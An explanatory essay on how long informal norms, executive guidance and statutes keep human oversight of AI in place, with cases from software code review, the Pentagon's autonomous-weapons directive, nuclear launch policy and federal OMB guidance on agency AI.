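# How durable are informal safety norms, compared with binding rules, for human oversight of AI?

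## Norms, guidance and binding rules, and what it takes to undo each

Human oversight of AI means that people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. For example, a programmer reads model-written code before it goes into a product, and a doctor reviews an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment when an algorithm has recommended the refusal. The law requires some of these checks. Many others exist because an agency head issued a memorandum, a company made a public promise, or colleagues still expect them of each other.

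How long a human check on AI lasts depends a good deal on who can end it. The head of a software team can drop a habit in an afternoon, while repealing a US federal statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress and, ordinarily, the president's signature. Several other instruments fall between these two, and the steps for undoing them differ, even though people may call them all "rules".

### From habit to statute

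An uncodified norm, the loosest of these instruments, is a practice that members of an organization expect of one another but that no law requires, even if the organization has written it down internally. Code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they join the shared code, is a long-lived example. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a researcher at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, traces the practice to 1976, when Fagan set out a formal method of inspecting code, and describes it as a cornerstone of software work ever since. Monperrus thinks that coding agents (AI systems that write, test and repair software on their own) have now made it unnecessary.

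A norm like that can end without anyone repealing it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes five months on a team at OpenAI where Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of the product's code. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Engineers could review changes but didn't have to, and over time the team handed almost all reviewing to other agents. Lopopolo explains that with agents producing so much, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same approach would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

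An organization can also write the expectation down as internal policy. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for turning source code into runnable programs, lets contributors use any AI tool but requires "a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a language model generated for them before they ask anyone else to look at it, and they are responsible for it as its authors. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, proposed the policy text, discussed it with other members on a public mailing list and reported good feedback from the project council. Anyone who wanted to weaken the policy would presumably have to go through the same public process.

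A company can remove a human check on its own, without such a debate. Anthropic, another AI developer, did so with its coding agent, Claude Code. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, on several subscription plans, the agent would by default stop asking users to approve each action. An automated check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, this mode had caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If the result holds in ordinary use, dropping the human check made users safer, so a durable safeguard is not always the better one.

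Guidance is a government's version of internal policy. It is a written policy, memorandum or directive that an executive body issues on its own authority and can withdraw in the same way. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on human judgment over autonomous weapons, is guidance, even if it feels binding to an officer who has to follow it. A new president can order agency heads to rescind (formally withdraw) guidance at once, according to a passage from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of the US Congress, in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. Executive orders are no more durable, because a later president can generally revoke or modify any of them, according to the CRS's *Executive Orders*, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of those that rest on power it delegated.

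A dispute about overtime pay shows how little procedure a US agency needs to reverse its guidance. In letters of 1999 and 2001, the Department of Labor said that mortgage-loan officers were not exempt from the overtime rules. In 2006, after issuing new regulations, it said they were exempt, and in 2010 it withdrew that letter and returned to its earlier position. It did not invite public comment on any of these interpretations. A trade association of mortgage lenders sued and lost in the Supreme Court in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The Court reasoned that federal law requires an agency to use the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue it. Since an agency can issue an interpretation without public comment, it can also withdraw one without public comment. People hurt by such a reversal can still argue in court that it was arbitrary, but they cannot demand a chance to comment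 first.

Companies and states also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken, though a regulator may still treat a false promise as a deception of customers. An AI developer's safety framework is one such commitment. It is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer can rewrite its own framework, and the main penalty for doing so is damage to its reputation. Voluntary commitments, technical standards and codes of conduct are all forms of soft law, which sets expectations without legal enforcement. A company usually cannot edit a standard that an outside body maintains, but it can stop following it.

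A binding rule is a statute, or a regulation made under one, that an outside body can enforce and that the organization it governs cannot repeal alone. Health insurance has examples of both. Federal regulations require private plans within Medicare, the US program for older people, to have a physician or other qualified professional review any refusal on medical grounds before issuing it, whatever the plan's software recommended. California's SB 1120, a statute that took effect in January 2025, requires insurers to leave such refusals to licensed clinicians rather than an AI tool.

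Repealing a US regulation is slow because the agency must follow the same steps it took to make the regulation, according to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021). It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final text, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. If someone then sues, the agency must explain why it changed course. It has to show that the new policy fits the statute and has good reasons behind it, address earlier factual findings that point the other way, and consider the people who relied on the old regulation. Courts have usually treated postponing a regulation's deadlines as an amendment too, so an agency cannot keep delaying them without going through the same process.

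The government can sometimes undo a regulation without the full rulemaking process. An agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause", and a new administration can generally withdraw a final regulation that has not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A president with a willing Congress may also use the Congressional Review Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?* presents as a quicker alternative to new rulemaking. The Act applies only to recent regulations, so a regulation is most vulnerable in its first months.

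Codification means writing an existing norm or piece of guidance into statute. Its main attraction is that no president can repeal a statute alone, so a new leader who dislikes the safeguard needs someone else's consent to remove it.

### Staying in force and being obeyed

Durability, as used so far, is whether a norm or rule stays in force over time. Compliance is whether people follow it while it is in force. Either can occur without the other. Programmers reviewed each other's code for decades although no general law required it. A regulation can also remain in force without being applied. Bowers and Sheffner explain that Congress may forbid an agency to spend money on implementing a rule, which leaves the rule's text unchanged. Non-implementation means leaving a rule in place while removing the staff, money or enforcement it needs.

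People can also comply with a norm less fully while still believing in it. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers' code output had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Its customers described the same problem, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic was launching an automated reviewer and had a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism is believable. A person still opens and approves each change but reads it less carefully, and a record of approvals would not show the difference.

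Rules that are not in law can also be formal. The US Navy's submarine safety program is an internal program with strict requirements and audits. On a much smaller scale, the OpenAI team that made human review optional had strict rules for the structure of its code. Lopopolo describes automated checks that reject any change in which one part of the program depends on another in a forbidden direction. No statute requires those checks, but an engineer in a hurry cannot argue for an exception. They remain weak in the sense that the team could delete them at any time.

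### Two pressures, five questions

Safeguards face two pressures in particular. The first is leadership change. A new president, agency head or chief executive has the authority to undo a predecessor's safeguards and may have a reason to do so. Such changes are visible and happen at identifiable moments.

It is harder to date when competition weakens a norm. When a rival moves faster, each hour a person spends checking an AI system's work puts an organization further behind, and it may trim the checking without a new leader or even a decision. Lopopolo writes about bottlenecks and never about rivals, but a bottleneck is a greater disadvantage once a competitor has removed its own. Improving technology also encourages less checking. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a "new norm" of human review "where it matters", for instance in legal questions and security-sensitive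 code, and adds that the work needing a person may look different with the next model, so the norm already allows for its own revision.

Five questions bring out how exposed a safeguard is to either pressure:

1. Who can change it? It may be one manager, an agency head, or a legislature and a president acting together.
2. By what procedure? A signature is enough for most guidance. A regulation needs a proposal, public comment and reasons that will stand up in court.
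3. Who would notice if it changed, or if people stopped following it?
4. Who can enforce it? A colleague can complain and an auditor can withhold a certificate, but only an outside body with legal powers can impose a fine.
5. What does it cost to keep, in money, in time and in ground lost to rivals?

Internal rules can be hard to verify from outside a company. In March, after trouble with the availability of Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. He reportedly told staff that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which would be a clear example of an internal rule on human oversight. A day later, Fortune (2026) carried Amazon's reply that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Amazon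 also said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders have no good way to settle whether the rule ever existed or, if it did, to tell whether Amazon later drops it.

### A survival calculation

A second decision-maker can make a safeguard much more durable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a norm has a 0.8 chance of surviving each change of leader. Its chance of surviving three changes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Now suppose a legislature codifies the norm. Each new leader still wants to remove it with probability 0.2, but also needs the legislature to agree, which it does one time in four. The chance of losing the safeguard at each change falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so its chance of surviving three changes rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86.

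Codifying the norm makes it more durable only because the legislature may refuse to undo it. Leaders often take office with their own party in control of the legislature, and if it agreed three times in four, the chance of survival would drop to 0.85 per change and 0.61 over three. That is not much better than the uncodified norm.

A constant 0.8 is also unrealistic. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied US executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found support for a theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on its fixed features and partly on the changing political climate. The fate of some policies is nearly certain once the election winner is known. For example, presidents have lifted or reinstated the US ban on aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions at every handover between the parties since 1993.

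The larger omission is that the calculation treats a safeguard as either present or gone, which leaves out non-implementation, reinterpretation and slow drift. If the codified rule, with its 0.86 chance of staying on the books, had only a 0.6 chance of keeping its inspectors, the chance of having both would fall back to 0.51 (a norm would need some discount of its own). The regulation on overtime pay kept the same wording between 2006 and 2010, but mortgage-loan officers went from exempt to not exempt under it. And when people gradually go from reading to skimming, there is no specific date on which the safeguard is lost.

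These probabilities are hard to estimate, and counting well-known cases will not supply them. Reporters write about a safeguard when it fails or when a new leader scraps it. Amazon's review practices became news because its site had problems, while fifty years of programmers routinely reading each other's code got little coverage. A tally of publicized cases would therefore make norms look more fragile than they are. There is a smaller error in the other direction, since the public may never hear about norms that fade inside a private company. Survival on paper can also mislead. Presidents have left most of their predecessors' executive orders in place, in many cases because the orders had already served their purpose and there was no need to revoke them. Deliberately adding norms that lasted partly corrects the balance, but the result is still a chosen sample. It can show how a norm came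 to hold or fail, but it gives no reliable rate for either.

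## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment over autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has been in force since November 2012, through three changes of president. No administration has withdrawn it, though any could have. But in June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to rewrite it within 90 days.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though people often think it does. Officials say that a human is always in the loop, but they are describing the department's practice, not its written policy.

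### From the 2012 text to the order of June 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the rule under President Barack Obama. It could stay in force for up to ten years, and the same limit applies to its replacement (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The Pentagon published that replacement in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for updating the rule, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It clarified the wording and the duties of different offices. It also set up a working group to help senior officials review weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed but saw a missed opportunity. It considered both versions an inadequate response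 to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

The directive probably lasted partly because its requirements are modest. Horowitz pointed out that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. A defense secretary who wants more autonomous weapons can develop them under the existing text and would gain little by repealing it.

Competition with other countries has nevertheless been pushing the Pentagon toward more autonomy in weapons. Senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China's larger forces. Bajak (2023) linked the program to lethal autonomy in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

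Trump issued the order on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies. He told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, because AI is changing quickly. The new version must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. The order doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep that requirement, tighten it or drop it and still claim to have followed instructions.

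A yearly review could keep the directive up to date with the technology, but it would also create many more opportunities to weaken it. Under the ten-year limit, a safeguard might go through one scheduled revision in a decade. If each yearly review had a 5% chance of removing the safeguard (an invented figure), the chance that it would survive ten reviews would be about 60% (0.95^10).

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rushed rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, hoping the host country would restrict American access to its bases. He asked six questions, including whether the group developing autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to preventing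 civilian harm, and wanted answers by June 26. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that Gallego had not yet heard back.

The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may still have written one, since it has to tell only Congress's defense committees about a change.

On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 2027 for a first working version. Such a command needs authorization by statute. The two officials behind the memo planned to consult Congress by the end of December, but added that without legislation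 the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive allows three kinds of weapon, which it distinguishes by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human is "in the loop" and selects the target or group of targets. The weapon then does the rest, as when a guided missile finds its own way to a chosen target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on.

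Its central requirement is that every such weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, no fixed level of judgment suits every situation, and the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

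Judgment also differs from control. The directive calls for people to help decide how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, and to determine that the use is careful and lawful, but they do not have to steer the weapon or confirm its targets. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a stretch of desert for an hour and destroy any radar of a certain model, without anyone looking at each radar first. The directive could still permit the mission, because a person who understood the drone's limits had chosen the place, the time and the kind of target.

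Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. If its way of operating changes, for instance through learning from new data, it must be tested again. One can show that a weapon fails these requirements, but it is hard to prove that a level of judgment was not "appropriate".

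The directive applies only to weapons, which leaves out much of military AI. NOTUS reports that AI models such as Anthropic's Claude can help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. A program that recommends targets to a human officer is not itself a weapon system, so the directive's tests and reviews do not obviously cover it. That many attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers working in parallel could share that load, so the figure does not show how carefully anyone checked each target. But at that pace, knowing that a human was involved may tell us little about how much judgment they exercised.

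*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors the more conservative option of updating the existing definitions. Either change could bring more systems under the directive without altering its famous phrase, and a narrower definition could quietly remove some.

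### The senior review and its exits

Fully autonomous weapons need senior approval in addition to ordinary weapons testing. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary responsible for acquisition. Any one of these officials can therefore hold up a weapon that the others favor. But they all work for the secretary of defense or advise the same chain of command.

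Many weapons never have to go through this review. The 2023 text exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no fully autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises while they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
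- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means such as jamming against equipment.

The Navy's Phalanx gun illustrates the defensive exemption. It can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, and a sailor could hardly approve each shot in the seconds available.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". This makes sense in a real emergency, but the directive lets the deputy secretary judge what is urgent, and many programs could look urgent during a war or a race with China.

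In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The military may not have tried to build anything autonomous enough to require one. Program managers may have avoided such designs because they did not want to face three senior officials, in which case the requirement was working as a deterrent. Or the exemptions may have been so broad that they covered nearly every weapon. The statement is consistent with all three explanations, so it cannot show that the review would stop a dangerous weapon.

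Since then the Pentagon has disclosed very little. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials seemed to follow an unwritten standard of not discussing which weapons had gone through the review process or would go through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. This silence is also an unwritten norm, and it has lasted through a change of administration.

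*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), published in October 2026, covered a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials described some weapons and other AI projects that did not always closely follow the department's broader AI guidelines. The finding shows that guidance can stay in force at the Pentagon while some projects follow it loosely, and it took an outside auditor to reveal this. Because these guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, the finding does not show that anyone skipped a senior review.

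### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that the military follows the law and its own policies, including a policy of keeping a human "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. The official added that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive contains no such requirement, and it defines a category of weapon for which the statement would be false. Some older weapons also contradict the claim if "in the loop" has its usual technical meaning. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop, who can stop it but does not select the target. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. That would match the directive, but it would also cover the desert drone, and most people who hear "a human is always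 in the loop" probably do not picture a machine that searches for targets on its own for an hour.

If the stricter practice exists, it is an uncodified norm. It has some support, because military officers are responsible for what their units do and have good reason to distrust a weapon that might hit their own side. Horowitz told NOTUS that a new directive was only a limited worry, saying the military can be trusted to put reliability first.

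But the practice is easy to end. The Pentagon could field a weapon that chooses its own targets without amending the directive, signing a waiver or notifying a committee, provided that the weapon passed the reviews that apply to it. Outsiders might not notice until much later, because the Pentagon does not say which weapons it has reviewed and has not publicly confirmed whether it has lethal autonomous weapons at all. The norm also becomes harder to keep as enemies get better at jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator and make a drone that must wait for approval useless. One reason for building fully autonomous weapons is that they could keep working in such conditions.

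### What Congress has written into law

Only executive branch officials can change, waive or enforce the directive. Congress has not changed this, but it has made it harder for the Pentagon to act unnoticed through three successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set military policy.

The act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and to describe and explain the change. The fiscal 2025 act calls for a comprehensive annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029. The fiscal 2026 act amends the US Code to require that the committees be notified of each waiver.

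A future secretary cannot cancel these duties alone, so they are more durable than the directive they refer to. But they are narrow. Congress cannot veto a change or a waiver, and the 30-day deadline lets the Pentagon change the policy first and explain it later. The committees can hold hearings, block funds or legislate, but only if a majority cares enough to act. If the president's party controls Congress, a notice may have no consequences. The annual report will also lapse after 2029 unless Congress renews it.

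Another gap is that the duty to report changes covers only this directive. Joint targeting doctrine, which describes how military staffs find, check and approve targets, is a separate document that the Pentagon can revise internally. Bloomberg reported a change to that doctrine in June 2026, the same month as the order to rewrite the directive. The 2024 provision does not require the Pentagon to tell the committees about such a change, although doctrine may have more influence than the directive on what an officer at a screen does.

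### Two versions of the fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went considerably further in June 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into statute (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Liang noted that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The draft tries to make it more concrete by listing required features. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, or shut it down, with fail-safe mechanisms that let them take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and record which targets it selected and by what logic. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and NOTUS reports that it would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

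The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the basic draft. Liang attributes the Senate's surge of interest partly to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, which had already led to a public fight with Anthropic.

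The House committee's version is shorter. It instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. The House text would require the Pentagon only to revise the policy, and the safeguards would remain guidance that the next secretary could rewrite. Under the Senate text, a secretary who wanted to drop the senior review would have to persuade Congress.

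Some of the Senate's requirements might also be stricter than the current directive. An operator cannot supervise or stop a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, so a law that required a working means of intervention throughout an attack might exclude the weapons the military wants for those conditions. The effect would be much smaller if the drone only had to shut itself down after losing contact. The law's effect would therefore depend largely on how Pentagon lawyers interpreted a few words, as the directive's does now with "appropriate".

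Writing the rule into law would not guarantee enough staff to carry out the tests, either. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the rule and also accepted the cut, the rule might go unimplemented from the first day.

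The bill had not become law by July 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House had passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to move toward debate failed on July 14 with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. Vincent's report suggests that the bill was still unsettled at the end of November. Officials planning the new drone command were then allowing for the possibility that legislation would not come, and the Senate bill includes a similar command. On average, Congress has finished these acts about 45 days into the fiscal year, which would have been mid-November.

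The obstacles had little to do with autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked the bill because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House had also arranged to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The annual defense act is a convenient way to write a safeguard into law because it nearly always passes eventually, but any unrelated dispute that delays the act also delays the safeguard.

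### Should the standard be in statute?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS the main reason for caution. Someone writes a policy and finds "six months later it's outdated because of new innovations". He added that the discussion must include what adversaries are doing, because the United States will need to respond to their new capabilities. Rounds was speaking about policy in general, but becoming outdated is a bigger problem for a statute, because the Pentagon can correct a directive in weeks if it wants to, while a law stays in force until both houses agree to change it.

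Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the Senate provisions, thinks the law has fallen behind. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," she said in a statement to NOTUS.

Horowitz has confidence in the military but also supports legislation. By this account, the 2023 directive was written to adapt to new technology, and a revision is not in itself alarming. Even so, Horowitz saw an opportunity for a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. It seems better for Congress to set that principle and the duty to test in law and leave the testing methods to the department, because a method might be outdated in six months, while a principle about who makes the decision would not be. Congress passes a defense act every year, so it has regular chances to correct a mistake, although those chances can come late, as they did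 in 2026.

This solution's weakness is that it depends on the principle having a clear meaning. The Senate draft would preserve a phrase that the people who work under it value mainly for its flexibility. If Congress put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without the accompanying list of features, the words would be very durable, but a future Pentagon would be almost as free as before to decide what they require. This would not make "a human is always in the loop" a legal rule, and neither chamber's committee proposed to do that.

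### Nuclear launch

The norm for nuclear weapons is much more definite. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

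That understanding is a voluntary commitment between states, with no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. Still, it has an advantage that the practice on drones lacks, because each nuclear power is safer if the other's missiles cannot launch on a computer's mistake. A country that gives up speed in drone warfare may lose battles to a rival that does not. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons also takes little extra work, because a US launch already requires an order from the president. But a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack and could come to rely heavily on whatever an automated system reports.

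The written policy behind the norm has proved less stable than the norm's wide acceptance might suggest. A framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum on AI in October 2024 forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from these decisions. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably ended the framework's prohibition too. This does not mean that the administration wants computers to launch missiles, since the same safeguard may appear in the classified annex that the order called for or in other nuclear directives. But a public prohibition on one of the least controversial points in military AI apparently disappeared as a side effect of replacing a predecessor's policy.

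Existing statutory language remains. In the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A president cannot rescind that declaration, but it forbids nothing specific and carries no penalty.

The Senate's fiscal 2027 draft would go further and categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. This ban is easier to write than a rule for drones because it concerns a single, rare decision and does not depend on the word "appropriate", but it would cover less than the 2022 policy, which also applied to the steps that inform the president. It would not by itself stop the military from using AI to warn the president of an attack under way,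 and the draft leaves out Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

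## Federal AI guidance after a change of president

The Pentagon's weapons directive has outlasted three changes of president. Most of President Biden's wider policy on AI in government was barely a year old when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day, but civilian agencies must still test their riskier AI systems, put people in charge of them and offer human review of harmful decisions. Biden's officials had set out those duties in a separate memorandum, which Trump's officials rewrote but largely kept.

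### How each document ended

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. It also instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to write guidance on how federal agencies use AI.

Trump was able to revoke Biden's executive order on AI simply by signing an order of his own. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal and gave officials 60 days to revise OMB's guidance. The new order did not include the earlier order's reporting duty for developers. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to establish that duty, but Biden left office before the department finished it. If the regulation had been final, the new administration would have needed a new rulemaking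 or a vote in Congress to remove it.

OMB's memorandum was harder to get rid of than the executive order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually called M-24-10, set out the Biden administration's requirements. It rested partly on the order but also on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires OMB to issue such guidance. OMB (2024) relied on the same act when a commenter questioned its power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. Trump could revoke the order, but the act still required his budget director to have some memorandum in place.

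The replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), came on April 3, 2025. It also withdrew the old memorandum, so agencies were never without a policy. Both memoranda draw on Executive Order 13960, a set of principles for trustworthy government AI that Trump signed in December 2020 and Biden left alone, so the principles have stayed in place through two changes of the party in the White House.

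The third document covered national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, to carry out an instruction in Executive Order 14110. Revoking an order evidently does not end everything officials issued under it, since NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after that order was revoked, until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026.

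But NSM-25 may have had little effect in those months. The framework that came with it gave agencies 180 days to start following its safeguards, which put the deadline on April 22, 2025, three months into the new administration. The framework's list of high-risk uses also referred to an appendix of M-24-10, which Vought had withdrawn 19 days before the deadline.

| | Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | M-24-10, replaced by M-25-21 in April 2025 | NSM-25 and its framework, replaced by NSPM-11 in June 2026 |
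|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Dropped from the order, but OMB's guidance still covers it | Kept in looser words; human review of harmful decisions remains | Reworded: general responsibility of commanders and agency heads replaces specific duties |
| Testing | Dropped: developers' reports on safety tests | Kept; a review at least once a year became a "periodic" one | Kept in general terms, with standard methods to follow |
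| Waivers | No direct equivalent | Kept almost word for word, with a new exemption for pilot programs | Dropped, along with the safeguards that agencies could waive |
| Prohibited uses | No list | No list in either; agencies must stop using AI that does not comply | Dropped: nine prohibited uses. Added: bans on censorship and ideological bias. Reworded: limits on surveillance |
| Notice to people affected | Dropped from the order | Dropped, along with the choice of a human alternative | Dropped: notice to federal staff about decisions on their jobs |

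### What civilian agencies still have to do

M-24-10 listed fifteen minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-25-21 lists seven for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, someone's benefits, credit or health. Twelve of the original fifteen practices survive in some form, because Vought merged several of them. For example, review by someone who did not help develop the system is now part of the impact assessment.

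The three requirements that disappeared all concerned the people affected by agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to tell the public when a service relied on AI, notify anyone who received an adverse decision because of it, and, where practicable, let people choose a human alternative. Agencies must still publish an inventory of their AI systems, but few people are likely to consult it before applying for a benefit.

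Dropping those notices also weakens the right to human review that Vought kept. Suppose an agency relies on an AI system to deny someone's disability claim. The old memorandum generally required the agency to tell the claimant that AI had led to the denial and, where applicable, how to appeal. Under the new one, the claimant can still ask for a timely human review but may never learn that AI led to the denial.

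Other changes are matters of degree. Young's version required agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, while Vought's requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". A system in which no person could step in quickly enough used to need a fail-safe, but now needs one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Both versions require training for operators, but only Young's mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Under M-25-21, which is strict on this point, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards just by having an official sign off at the end.

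The waiver rules barely changed. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment, if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. But M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs "of limited scale and duration" once the chief AI officer has certified them, and it sets no maximum scale or duration. Previously, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system on the presumed high-risk list did not belong there. Now another "appropriate agency official" can do so and notify the officer in writing.

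M-24-10 had required agencies to comply by December 1, 2024, or stop using any noncompliant system, unless they had an extension or a waiver. Vought also moved that deadline to April 3, 2026. OMB could change the date just by issuing a new memorandum, which an agency cannot do to delay a regulation.

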